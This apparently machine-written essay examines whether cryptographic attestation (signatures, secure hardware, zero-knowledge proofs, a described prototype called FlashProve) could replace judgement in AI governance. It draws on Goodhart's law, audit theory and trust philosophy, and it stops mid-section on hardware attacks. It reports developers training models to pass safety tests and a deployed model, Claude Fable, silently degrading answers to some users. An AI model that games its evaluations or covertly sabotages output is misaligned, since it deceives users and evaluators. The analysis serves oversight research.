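# Cryptographic attestation as a substitute for judgement in AI governance

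## What a cryptographic attestation states and what it leaves open

A cryptographic attestation is a statement about a computer system, file or computation that is signed or mathematically proved so that other people can check it. For example, some cameras sign the photographs they take, and some processors issue signed reports on the program they are running. A company that sells access to a language model can now prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, though doing so is slow and adds some expense.

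These tools interest people who work on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions meant to keep AI systems in check) because outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies tell them. A customer who sends a question to a hosted model cannot tell which model wrote the answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to the public. An attestation can settle questions like these without anyone having to take the company's word.

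The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, emphasizes this separation because it keeps the attestation as an input to the decision. The relying party usually wants to know something further, such as whether a photograph shows a real event or whether a model is safe to use in a hospital. The attestation almost never states this underlying claim.

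### Signatures and certificates

Two of the other mechanisms build on the digital signature. A signer holds a private key, which is a large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, the signer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the message changes, and combines it with the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check the signature. Unless somebody has broken the mathematics, the check succeeds only if a holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

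A public key is just a number, though, so the checker also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given person or firm. The authority has its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a key that the checker's software accepts without further checks, usually because the maker of the browser or operating system put it there. That key is called a root of trust, as is any chip or organisation whose honesty and security all the later checks assume.

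A valid signature therefore means that someone with access to the key signed these exact bytes, and that an authority vouched for the key's owner. It protects the record's integrity, meaning that the record is unaltered and comes from the stated source, but it does not show that the record is true. If an employee signs an expense claim for a taxi ride that never happened, the signature is valid and the document is unaltered, but the claim is false. A receipt that an AI company signs for its own replies can be false in the same way. The independent researcher Song (2026) describes such a receipt in *FlashProve-Next* as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

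### Reports from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can produce a signed report of which code it is running. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the code, called a measurement. A key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer then signs the measurement and data from whoever requested the report. If that data includes a fresh random number, nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value.

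The chip signs the report, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip. A valid report means that a genuine processor of this make recorded this fingerprint for the code and kept the memory isolated. Somebody still has to know what the program with that fingerprint does. Different kinds of hardware report are also easy to confuse. A security token can attest that a key originated inside it and cannot leave, but Unmitigated Risk notes that such a report gives no information about what code is running.

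Often the relying party never sees the raw report. Another service, such as Google's Play Integrity for Android phones, reads it and returns a simple verdict, so the relying party must trust one more organisation. Song objects that hardware reports for AI services shift trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the hardware's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through such things as timing or power use. Researchers have broken this kind of hardware more than once, so the objection has some force.

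### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation ran as stated, without revealing the secret inputs and without anyone needing to sign anything. For a language model, the secret inputs are the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Most leading companies guard their weights closely.

The designers first rewrite the program as a very large system of equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. A correct run of the program produces a table of values that satisfies every equation. The prover commits to this table by publishing a hash of it, so any later change to an entry can be detected. The verifier then asks random questions about the table.

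Why a few random questions are enough is easiest to see in a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that H is the sum of g(x₁, …, xₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, where g is a polynomial. Adding up 2ⁿ terms is too much work for the verifier. Instead:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable, supposedly the same sum with x₁ left open.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H, picks a random number r₁, and asks the prover to justify the value s₁(r₁) in the same way, with x₁ now fixed at r₁.
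3. After n rounds, all that is left is a single value of g at a random point, which the verifier can check against the commitment.

A prover who starts with a false H has to send a wrong polynomial somewhere, and two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. A false H therefore passes with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the random numbers can take. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving the output of language models, draws these numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴. With 40 variables and degree 3, a false sum would pass less than once in 2¹¹⁷ attempts. In practice, the prover's software derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far instead of getting them from a live verifier, so the proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

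A valid proof means that the prover holds secret inputs that match the published commitment and produce the stated output under the proof's equations. Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the hash function, the checking program and the translation from program to equations. If the designers leave out an equation, which is a common mistake, a valid proof can cover a computation that nobody intended.

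### Signed histories for photographs and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. A camera or editing program writes a list of assertions about the file (which device made it, what edits followed), ties the list to the file with a hash, and signs the result. A time-stamping service may add a second signature. The viewer's software checks that nobody has altered the file or the assertions since signing, and it shows who signed.

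In an attestation specification for an earlier version of its standard, C2PA describes a well-formed signature as evidence that the creator of the record had access to the signing key at the time. C2PA leaves it to others to choose the trust roots, which determine which signers count. The specification also describes a phone app that could attest that an image came from the phone's sensor and that the operating system was up to date, which can "markedly increase the likelihood that an image is of a real scene". It seems reasonable to claim only a higher likelihood, because the sensor would record a staged scene or a good print of a fake just as faithfully. The signing itself can also fail. In 2025, a flaw in a Nikon camera let a photographer get valid credentials for a picture the camera had not taken.

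### FlashProve, from commitment to check

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released FlashProve, a research prototype built with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the team built it because users cannot rule out that a routing service swapped in a cheaper model, or that an attacker tampered with the stream of text. The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one).

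The provider first runs the weights through a program once, offline, and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, and according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the commitment covers about 16 million requests. The commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of uses. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

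The proofs come after the replies, in batches. Each prompt and its reply must together fit into 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 English words, which is far less than current services allow. With 24 requests in a batch, the H100 processes about 111 tokens a second, so a full batch of requests at that limit takes nearly four minutes. A single request runs at 17 tokens a second and would take about one minute.

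To check a reply, the client downloads 6.5 megabytes once, plus a proof of about 18.8 megabytes for each request. Checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and the client needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

Pogorelec reports that proving replies with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as simply running the model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That rules out proving every reply of a large commercial service, though probably not spot checks. FlashProve is still much faster than what came before. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

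According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token and shows that it is the model's most probable continuation of the text before it. This is narrower than press accounts suggest, which describe FlashProve as proving that a given model generated a given reply. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve does not check sampling, the controlled randomness with which most services choose their words, and it does not detect whether someone has cut a reply short. Solberg has built a competing system and so has an incentive to emphasize these limits, but the claims are specific, concern published code, and are easy for others to check.

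FlashProve's proof also covers a whole-number version of the model rather than the one ordinarily run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results shift slightly with the hardware and batch size, and an exact proof needs results that don't vary. Solberg reports that this version's top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Such differences don't necessarily make a model worse. With Solberg's own system, the top choice differed at about 14% of positions on one model, while two other models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Anthropic's team ran no such tests, so it is unknown whether FlashProve's version performs worse than the original.

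Song considers using the whole-number version a basic flaw because commercial services don't run it. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real computation and allows for rounding. Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Methods that need less computation give up something else. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a protocol about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a small model, but with different guarantees. Any of these systems could show a customer the word "valid", but its meaning would depend on the system.

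The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs all match. There are two checking programs. The slow one, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++, is for everyday use. It agreed with the slow one on every test proof, which is good evidence that the two match but does not prove it. The proving program has not been formally verified at all. This matters less for catching cheats, because a faulty proof should fail the check, than for keeping the weights secret.

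Claude did much of the work, and Constantin reports that the team turned to Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the repository, nearly 400 megabytes, alongside a 114-page protocol paper. No relying party is going to read all that, but someone needs to read the Lean theorem statements, which are far shorter than their proofs, and confirm that they mean what people think they mean. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

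### From a proved reply to a reliable one

The team suggests some uses that show how much a relying party might want to read into a proof. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports two of them. In one, a developer claims that a leading cybersecurity model checked its software library for vulnerabilities. In the other, a company claims that a suitable model approved its business plan. Others would need a way to verify these claims. Сизов adds that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

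With a proof that covers the whole reply, an investor could confirm that the model produced the words of approval. But presumably the investor wants to know whether the plan is any good. To get from "this model produced this reply" to "this reply is reliable", the investor needs at least the following:

1. The commitment belongs to the model the investor has in mind. A commitment is a fingerprint of some set of weights, and someone has to vouch for the link between the fingerprint and a product name.
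2. The whole-number version of the model is about as good as the version that people have tested and used.
3. The company did not ask fifty times, with fifty different prompts, and keep the one reply it liked. Each of the fifty would come with a valid proof.
4. The facts in the prompt were true, along with anything the model looked up. Song lists the truth of outside tools' outputs among the things a proof does not cover.
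5. The model is good at judging business plans.

To get to "this model is safe" takes a different set of premises:

1. Someone tested the model for the dangers that matter, and tested it well.
2. The results carry over to the setting in which people now use it.
3. The rest of the system, meaning the hidden instructions, filters and tools around the model, does not undo what the tests found.

A recent episode shows why the premise about the rest of the system matters. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable in June 2026, the documentation disclosed that the system would silently degrade answers if a classifier detected someone using Fable for frontier language-model development. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts the episode and quotes the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". After public protest, Anthropic switched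 to a visible fallback to another model. If Fable's replies had carried strict proofs of every token against the original commitment, those proofs should usually have failed under steering vectors or fine-tuning, which change the arithmetic. A modified prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the user would have noticed it only if the proof covered the full prompt and the user could read that prompt.

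Someone who relies on an ordinary, unproved reply also needs nearly all of these premises, so it would be unfair to count them against the proof. They also have to take the provider's word for which model answered, which the proof would let them check. Whether that check leaves people better off depends on what they then do about the other premises.

### The concern, and what would not count as an instance of it

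The worry about attestations in AI governance is that trust moves to parties whom nobody has examined, and that the institution relying on the attestation stops assessing the underlying claim. Either can happen without the other. A regulator might study a model carefully while relying on a chip maker it knows nothing about, or it might audit the chip maker thoroughly and never assess what the model does.

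Implicit trust is reliance on a party or component that one has not examined. The term is familiar from network security, where companies used to trust any device inside their own network. Under the "zero trust" approach, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out in SP 800-207 in 2020, each request for access is checked, and location or ownership alone is not enough to grant it. This still leaves what SP 800-207 calls an implicit trust zone, the area behind the last checkpoint, where, as in an airport departure lounge, nobody is checked again. SP 800-207 advises keeping this zone small. Because some implicit trust remains, the name "zero trust" is slightly misleading, and attempts to make AI governance "trustless" through cryptography are likely to run into the same difficulty.

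Relying on a FlashProve proof requires trusting the hash function, the checking program, the equations, whoever read the Lean statements, and whoever tied the commitment to a model's name. But most of this is public, and before the proof the customer had to trust the provider for everything. Moving trust is a loss only if the people now trusted have had less scrutiny than those trusted before, which will vary from case to case.

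The other part of the concern is substitution, which occurs when an institution treats a valid attestation as settling the underlying claim, so that nobody assesses the claim any longer. This differs from ordinary, sensible reliance on a check, which is necessary because no institution can verify everything for itself. A pharmacist, for example, hands over a sealed box of medicine without repeating the clinical trials.

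Relying on an attestation is most clearly sensible when it proves which version of a model is running, a use that drew considerable attention at a 2026 workshop. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, this proof would let an auditor see whether the model is the version that third parties evaluated or a modified one for which the results no longer hold. The auditor already knows who evaluated the model and can read their findings, so the open question is whether the running model is the one they evaluated, and the attestation answers it.

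A hospital might receive the same proof and, because an approved model is verifiably running, cancel its own trial of how the model handles its patients' records, even though nobody else has assessed this. The proof is as valid as the auditor's and would look the same in the files. One way to tell the two cases apart is to suppose that the attestation is valid but the underlying claim is false, and ask whether the institution's procedure would still reveal the problem. The auditor's evaluation might reveal it, but nothing at the hospital would until something went wrong with a patient.

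## Theoretical arguments for and against the concern

An institution that relies on an attestation uses something it can check as a proxy for something it cannot. The hospital that cancelled its trial knew that an approved model was running, and took this to mean that the model would handle patients' records well. People used proxies long before cryptography, and there is a fair amount of theory about how proxies fail. Most of that theory was developed without mathematical proofs in mind, so it is not obvious which of the known failures remain when nobody can falsify the proxy.

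### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four distinct failures that people describe with this phrase. In the paper's basic setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold c. Here G could be how safe a model is, M its score on a safety test, and c the pass mark. The discussion below assumes that the attestation is perfect, so that it proves this model got this score on this test.

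Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting the highest scores also favours models whose errors raised their scores. Suppose a government office buys the model with the best attested score out of several hundred. True safety averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds random error with the same spread. If the model scores 80, the proof establishes that score, but the best estimate of its true safety is 65, because on average only half of the 30 points above the mean reflect true safety.

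Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest variant to beat and recommends "just use Bayes". The two views are compatible, because a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can correct the 80 to 65 and won't be disappointed on average, but will still sometimes buy a model that scored well by luck when a better one was on offer.

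In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. An attested test might measure how often a model refuses dangerous medical requests. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more may well be more careful in general. But the model with the highest attested refusal rate might also refuse to tell a nurse the maximum dose of morphine. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

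The harm from selecting hard on a measure depends on the gaps between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy (roughly, how often very large gaps occur), and harm is more likely when the tails are long. Suppose a bug makes the test program count empty replies as safe, so that a model that crashes on every hard question gets a perfect score. An office that always buys the top scorer will buy that model, but the bug hardly matters to one that picks at random among the models that pass.

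Causal Goodhart occurs when a regulator's intervention changes the relationship the regulator was relying on. Suppose firms that voluntarily attest to their safety tests have fewer accidents, because careful managers are more likely both to attest and to prevent accidents. A regulator sees this pattern and requires every firm to attest. Every firm complies with a valid proof, but an attestation no longer indicates careful managers. Having to run the tests may make some firms more careful, but the regulator can't expect accident rates to fall to the level of the original volunteers.

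Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the regulator's own incentive leads people to game the measure, as in the possibly legendary story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An AI developer who knows what the test looks like can train a model on similar questions until it passes, without making it any safer outside the test. The attested score is then genuine but almost worthless as evidence of the model's safety.

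### Which variants cryptography can block

Cryptography is good at stopping the easier ways of cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which alters the measure without affecting what the pupils have learned. A developer could do the same by editing a score, making up a test run, or testing a more cautious model than the one it sells. An attestation rules out all of these if its roots of trust are sound.

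*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists "input spoofing and filtering" separately from adversarial misalignment. Signatures stop most spoofing, because an outsider cannot insert data under someone else's name, but they do less against filtering. If a developer must enter every test run in a log, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, nobody can later remove a bad run without detection. But the log will not show runs that the developer made on another machine and never entered.

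Cryptography can also make it harder to train to the test. The developer could publish a commitment to the model's weights before the evaluator draws questions at random, which would prevent it from tuning the model to those questions. Sumcheck uses the same order, but it works because a false claim fails at almost every random point. Random questions may miss an unsafe model, because it may behave badly only on the few questions that matter. The developer can also still train on the general kind of question, which helps nearly as much as training on the exact questions if the evaluator draws from a pool that developers have been studying for two years.

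Even a perfect proof does not remove the regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law, because in all three the score is correct and honestly reported. A regulator can reduce noise by demanding more test runs, and proofs can show that those runs took place, but this helps only a little with what is a measurement problem.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much these effects matter depends on how much optimisation is applied to the proxy. Attestation may well increase that optimisation. Few developers will spend a month of training to get a reported pass while buyers give it little weight. They have more reason to do so once the pass comes with a proof and buyers act on it.

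### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 600 of 1,000 models are safe, so before any test a randomly chosen model has a 0.6 chance of being safe. Safe models pass a certain test 90% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 50% of the time.

At first, developers report their own results, and 60% of those whose model fails report a pass anyway.

1. Of the 600 safe models, 540 pass and 60 fail. Developers report 36 of those failures as passes, which makes 576 reported passes.
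2. Of the 400 unsafe models, 200 pass and 200 fail. Developers report 120 of those failures as passes, which makes 320.
3. Altogether 896 models have a reported pass, and the chance that one of them is safe is 576/896, or 0.64.

A reported pass raises a buyer's estimate of the chance that a model is safe only from 0.60 to 0.64. If buyers count a pass only when it comes with a valid attestation, the 156 false reports are excluded. That leaves 540 safe models and 200 unsafe ones, and the chance that a passing model is safe rises to 540/740, or 0.73.

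The developers then train their models to pass the test. Safe models now pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 85%, so 570 safe models and 340 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a passing model is safe is therefore 570/910, or about 0.63. Every attestation is still valid, but a proved pass is now slightly weaker evidence of safety than an unproved pass was at the start.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a model is safe after a pass equal the odds before it, multiplied by the rate at which safe models show a pass divided by the rate at which unsafe models do. The odds before are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The ratio of the two rates is 0.96/0.80 = 1.2 for a reported pass and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for an attested one. After developers train to the test, it is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. The proof removes only misreporting, so it can raise the ratio only as far as the test itself distinguishes safe models from unsafe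 ones.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the proof made things worse. A fair comparison also needs the case in which developers train to the test and go on misreporting 60% of their failures:

| Chance that a model with a pass is safe | Developers' own reports | Attested results |
|---|---|---|
| Before developers train to the test | 576/896 = 0.64 | 540/740 = 0.73 |
| After developers train to the test | 588/964 = 0.61 | 570/910 = 0.63 |

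The attested figure is higher in both rows. If the developers don't change their behaviour, a buyer who knows the pass rates gains from the proof.

The drop from 0.64 to 0.63 counts against attestation only if attestation is what led developers to train to the test. This is plausible, because a developer who can simply lie has little reason to pay for such training, but once lying becomes impossible, it may be the next cheapest way to get a pass. Even then, the direct loss here is small, as the number of unsafe models with a pass rises from 320 to 340.

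A buyer who still believes 0.73 when the right figure is 0.63 makes a larger mistake, and must have stopped asking how good the test is. The reason a buyer would stop asking has to come from how institutions and people behave, because the arithmetic doesn't explain it.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, proposed one explanation in the 1990s, which he called the audit society. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government departments. Power argued that much of it was a ritual that reassured people and recorded that checking had taken place, while its effect on the work itself remained unclear. Auditors can rarely observe the quality of teaching or surgery directly, so they examine the organisation's own quality controls, and the organisation changes how it works to produce records they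 can examine. In some places the paperwork becomes disconnected from the real work, which carries on as before, while in others staff start doing whatever leaves a good record. Scandals that expose failed audits usually lead to demands for more auditing.

A developer can use an attestation to prove that it ran a test, but not that the test was the right one to run. An institution that insists on proofs will therefore collect plenty of evidence about test runs and very little about the choice of tests. If an attested model then does harm, adding another attestation will probably be simpler than working out what the evaluators should have looked for.

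On the other hand, audit rituals persist partly because nobody quite knows what an auditor's opinion means. The content of a cryptographic proof is exact, so anyone who reads it closely can list what it leaves out. This should make empty reassurance harder to sustain, at least among people who read the proof.

Power's thesis also has critics. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges its "extraordinary degree of success" well beyond accounting but rejects the label "audit society". Power's own *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) gives a self-critical account of how the thesis came about. The thesis's main weakness as evidence about attestation is that it describes how checking can become empty but doesn't establish how often this happens. Audits can also give justified comfort. If a hospital audits its handwashing and infections fall, patients are right to feel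 safer.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the habit of not asking

In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) calls having more trust "a stupid aim", because what matters is whether those who receive trust are trustworthy. "Sensible people want to place their trust where it is deserved", and to place their mistrust just as well. To do this, they need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

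An attested test result is good evidence that the developer reported it honestly, and a long series of such results is some evidence that the developer is reliable. Both are much weaker evidence of competence, because a developer can be honest about its test scores and still be bad at making models safe. If valid proofs lead people to trust a developer more in general, the evidence does not support some of that extra trust.

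In her BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill (2002) complained that public bodies choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that publishing more information does little for people who have no way to assess it. The complaint about information applies only partly to proofs, since a program can check a proof for someone who could never read it. The complaint about indicators applies fully, because people will be tempted to favour properties that are easy to prove, just as they favour indicators that are easy to measure.

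O'Neill's account also contains an argument for attestation. She holds that people give good evidence of trustworthiness when they make themselves vulnerable to those who rely on them, as a shop does when it lets customers return what they bought. A company that publishes a commitment to its model's weights and offers proofs against it makes itself vulnerable in a similar way, because its customers can detect whether it has used a different model.

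O'Neill holds that placing trust well takes judgement. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes another kind of trust, in which a person has set judgement aside and takes an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. A person who trusts a rope in this sense accepts that it will hold and tends to dismiss questions about whether it will. Experienced climbers stop thinking about the rope, which frees their attention for the climb. They may have researched ropes carefully beforehand, and they can still reopen the question, but they now need a stronger reason to do so than they needed to question the rope while deciding whether to trust it.

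Applied to an institution, this nearly describes substitution. Nguyen doesn't present the attitude as a vice, because human beings have limited minds and cannot keep every question open. Its whole point is "to create efficiency by removing checks", so an institution cannot have the efficiency without the vulnerability. Nguyen describes gullibility as being too quick to adopt the attitude, especially towards new technology.

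One of Nguyen's examples seems relevant to regulators. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory may doubt memory in general yet never doubt her own recollection of breakfast. She still trusts her memory, because she accepts what she remembers in each particular case. A regulator could likewise publish thoughtful guidance on the limits of attestation and still approve every application that has a valid attestation. The guidance would be a poor indication of whether attestation had replaced judgement, so one would have to look at the individual decisions.

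Nguyen also worries that people hand parts of their thinking to systems that depend on other systems, any of which may change without the users' knowledge. For example, Google Search relies on modules from thousands of researchers and institutions. Attestation can reduce this worry, because anyone who checks the hardware's reports can see when the code has changed.

### Blockchain as a "confidence machine"

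Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies, are an earlier attempt to put cryptographic checking in the place of trusted institutions. Enthusiasts called them "trustless". De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, argue that what they actually produce is confidence. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they use "trust" for a decision that someone makes with the risk in view, such as buying a used car on the word of the seller. "Confidence" is the state of a person who expects a system to work and doesn't consider any alternative. (What Nguyen calls unquestioning trust is closer to confidence in this vocabulary, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers together.)

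On their account, open code, sound mathematics and payments to the people who maintain the ledger all raise confidence. But the ledger still depends on people, so its users have to trust them. Bitcoin's users rely on miners (whose computers add entries to the ledger), a small group of core developers, exchanges and regulators. In September 2019, the three largest groups of miners controlled nearly half of the network's computing power. Earlier, in 2013, an incompatibility between two versions of the Bitcoin software had split the ledger in two, and the largest groups of miners chose which branch to continue. This repaired the network, but it also showed that a few operators acting together could decide what the ledger contained.

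De Filippi and colleagues observe that people who knowingly take a risk tend to blame themselves when it goes badly, whereas people who were confident blame somebody else. This suggests that moving from trust to confidence can make people less watchful even when it makes them safer. De Filippi (2022) adds that most people do not understand the technology and blindly "trust" it to be "trustless". With AI attestations, chip makers and the people who write checking programs would be in the same position as blockchain miners.

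The concern looks more serious for AI than for Bitcoin in one respect. Someone who receives a Bitcoin payment mainly wants to know that the network accepts the transaction. The ledger's rules largely determine that, so confidence in the procedure is nearly all the recipient needs. A hospital using an AI model wants to know how the model will treat its patients, and no procedure on a computer determines that.

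### The case for relying on proofs

Institutions have to delegate. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that planning requires more information than people can gather and verify for themselves. De Filippi and colleagues similarly argue that trust saves effort, both because someone else does the task and because the person who trusts them spends less time supervising it. A hospital that tried to verify everything about an AI system itself would never finish, and its patients would meanwhile go without any benefit the system could offer.

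Attestation should be compared with what would realistically happen without it. Often, somebody would just read a document from the vendor, though the concern about substitution can suggest that a thoughtful committee would study the model and reach its own view. Judgement can also be lazy, biased or bought, and a committee that lacks the expertise to evaluate a model will end up trusting a consultant it hasn't examined either.

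Given that institutions will use proxies, it is better to use one that is hard to fake. In the worked example, 156 of the 896 reported passes are lies, and attestation removes them all. The effect on incentives may be more important. With self-reporting, a safe model ends up with a pass 96% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time, so making a model safe raises its chance of a pass by 16 percentage points. With attestation, the gain is 40 points. After developers have trained to the test, the gain is 10 points with attestation and 4 without. Honest developers would also benefit from attestation because their competitors couldn't lie about test results.

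Proofs also make it easier to learn from failures. If an unsafe model with a reported pass causes an accident, investigators must first find out whether the developer lied, as happened with 120 of the 320 unsafe models with reported passes. If the pass was attested, they know immediately that the test missed the problem. Over several years, this could improve safety more than the initial gain in accuracy, because it would show evaluators which tests to replace. It is also a reasonable answer to the charge of ritual, because a bad test's failure can no longer be blamed on a false report.

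Attestation could also free evaluators to work on questions that need expert judgement, which is scarce. An evaluator with two weeks to test a model may use several days to establish which version they received and whether the logs are complete. A program can settle these routine facts, leaving more time for questions such as whether the test covers the dangers that matter. This benefit depends on the evaluator keeping the full two weeks, and a manager who sees that the routine checks have become automatic may decide that one week is enough.

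Defenders of attestation can also argue that when a proof replaces judgement, the fault is mainly the institution's, since an office that accepts a proof uncritically would have accepted a glossy brochure too. This argument has some merit, but a brochure looks like advertising, and a good evaluator's report contains reservations that a reader would have to ignore. A proof is either valid or invalid and has no place for reservations. Experiments would have to test whether this makes people more prone to surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it measures.

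### When substitution would do net harm

Substitution does harm on balance only if an institution loses more by no longer assessing the underlying claim than it gains from the proof. The invented numbers give a rough idea of when this happens. Suppose a hospital used to run its own trial of every model with a reported pass, and the trial caught 70% of the unsafe ones, so 96 of the 320 unsafe models got through. The hospital now requires an attested pass and drops the trial, and 200 get through. If it had required an attested pass and kept the trial, and the trial still caught 70%, only 60 would have got through.

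In general, let R be the number of unsafe models with a reported pass, A the number with an attested pass, and c the share of unsafe models that the institution's own check catches. Replacing the check with the proof lets through more unsafe models when

A > R(1 − c).

With R = 320 and A = 200, replacing the hospital's trial with the proof lets through more unsafe models if c, the share of them the trial catches, is above 0.375. A trial that caught only a quarter would let through 240, compared with 200 under the proof, so the hospital would do better to rely on the proof. If developers have trained to the test and would have done so even without attestation, R is 376 and A is 340. The threshold then falls to about 0.1, so even a weak check would usually do better than the proof. If attestation itself prompted the training, R is 320 and A is 340, and the change lets through more unsafe models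 even if the old check caught nothing.

The formula counts only unsafe models that get through, but a trial also costs money, delays useful products and rejects some safe models. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more failures to avoid these drawbacks for a program that drafts appointment letters. That choice would be much harder to defend for a program that sets insulin doses.

The concern also depends on several other conditions, one of which is that nobody else assesses the claim. A pharmacist can safely hand over a sealed box because a regulator has reviewed the trials. The danger arises when a hospital assumes that the regulator examined the model, the regulator assumes that the evaluator did, and the evaluator attested only to a score.

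The error also has to last. If a model makes mistakes with invoices, the accounts department will probably notice within a month, regardless of the attestation, and somebody will reopen the question. Rare, severe failures give no such early warning. Nguyen's account suggests that weak warnings will not be enough, because people who have stopped questioning something need a stronger reason to start again.

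The result also depends on who applies for attestations. The example assumes that 60% of the models are safe whether or not developers have to prove their results. If weaker developers are keener to obtain a proof, as may have happened with privacy seals on websites, the share of safe models will be lower among those with a proof. If that share is 50%, a model with an attested pass has a 0.64 probability of being safe, the same as a model with an unproved report had when the share was 60%.

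Finally, the concern holds only if the attestation is the reason the institution stopped checking. If the hospital would have cancelled its trial anyway for lack of money, it would have relied on either a reported pass or an attested one. At the original pass rates, 320 unsafe models would pass with reported results and 200 with attested results, so the hospital is better off with the proof.

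## Security research on who must still be trusted

The comparison between the hospital's trial and the proof relied on the assumption that a valid attestation is always genuine, so that a developer whose model fails a test cannot show a pass. Security researchers have tested this assumption by attacking the chip, the design of the proof system, and the code that does the checking, and they have broken all three. A check also depends on whoever keeps the list of approved software, who can undermine it without breaking anything.

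### Secure hardware in the hands of its owner

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, and this encryption is the main defence against someone with physical access to the machine.

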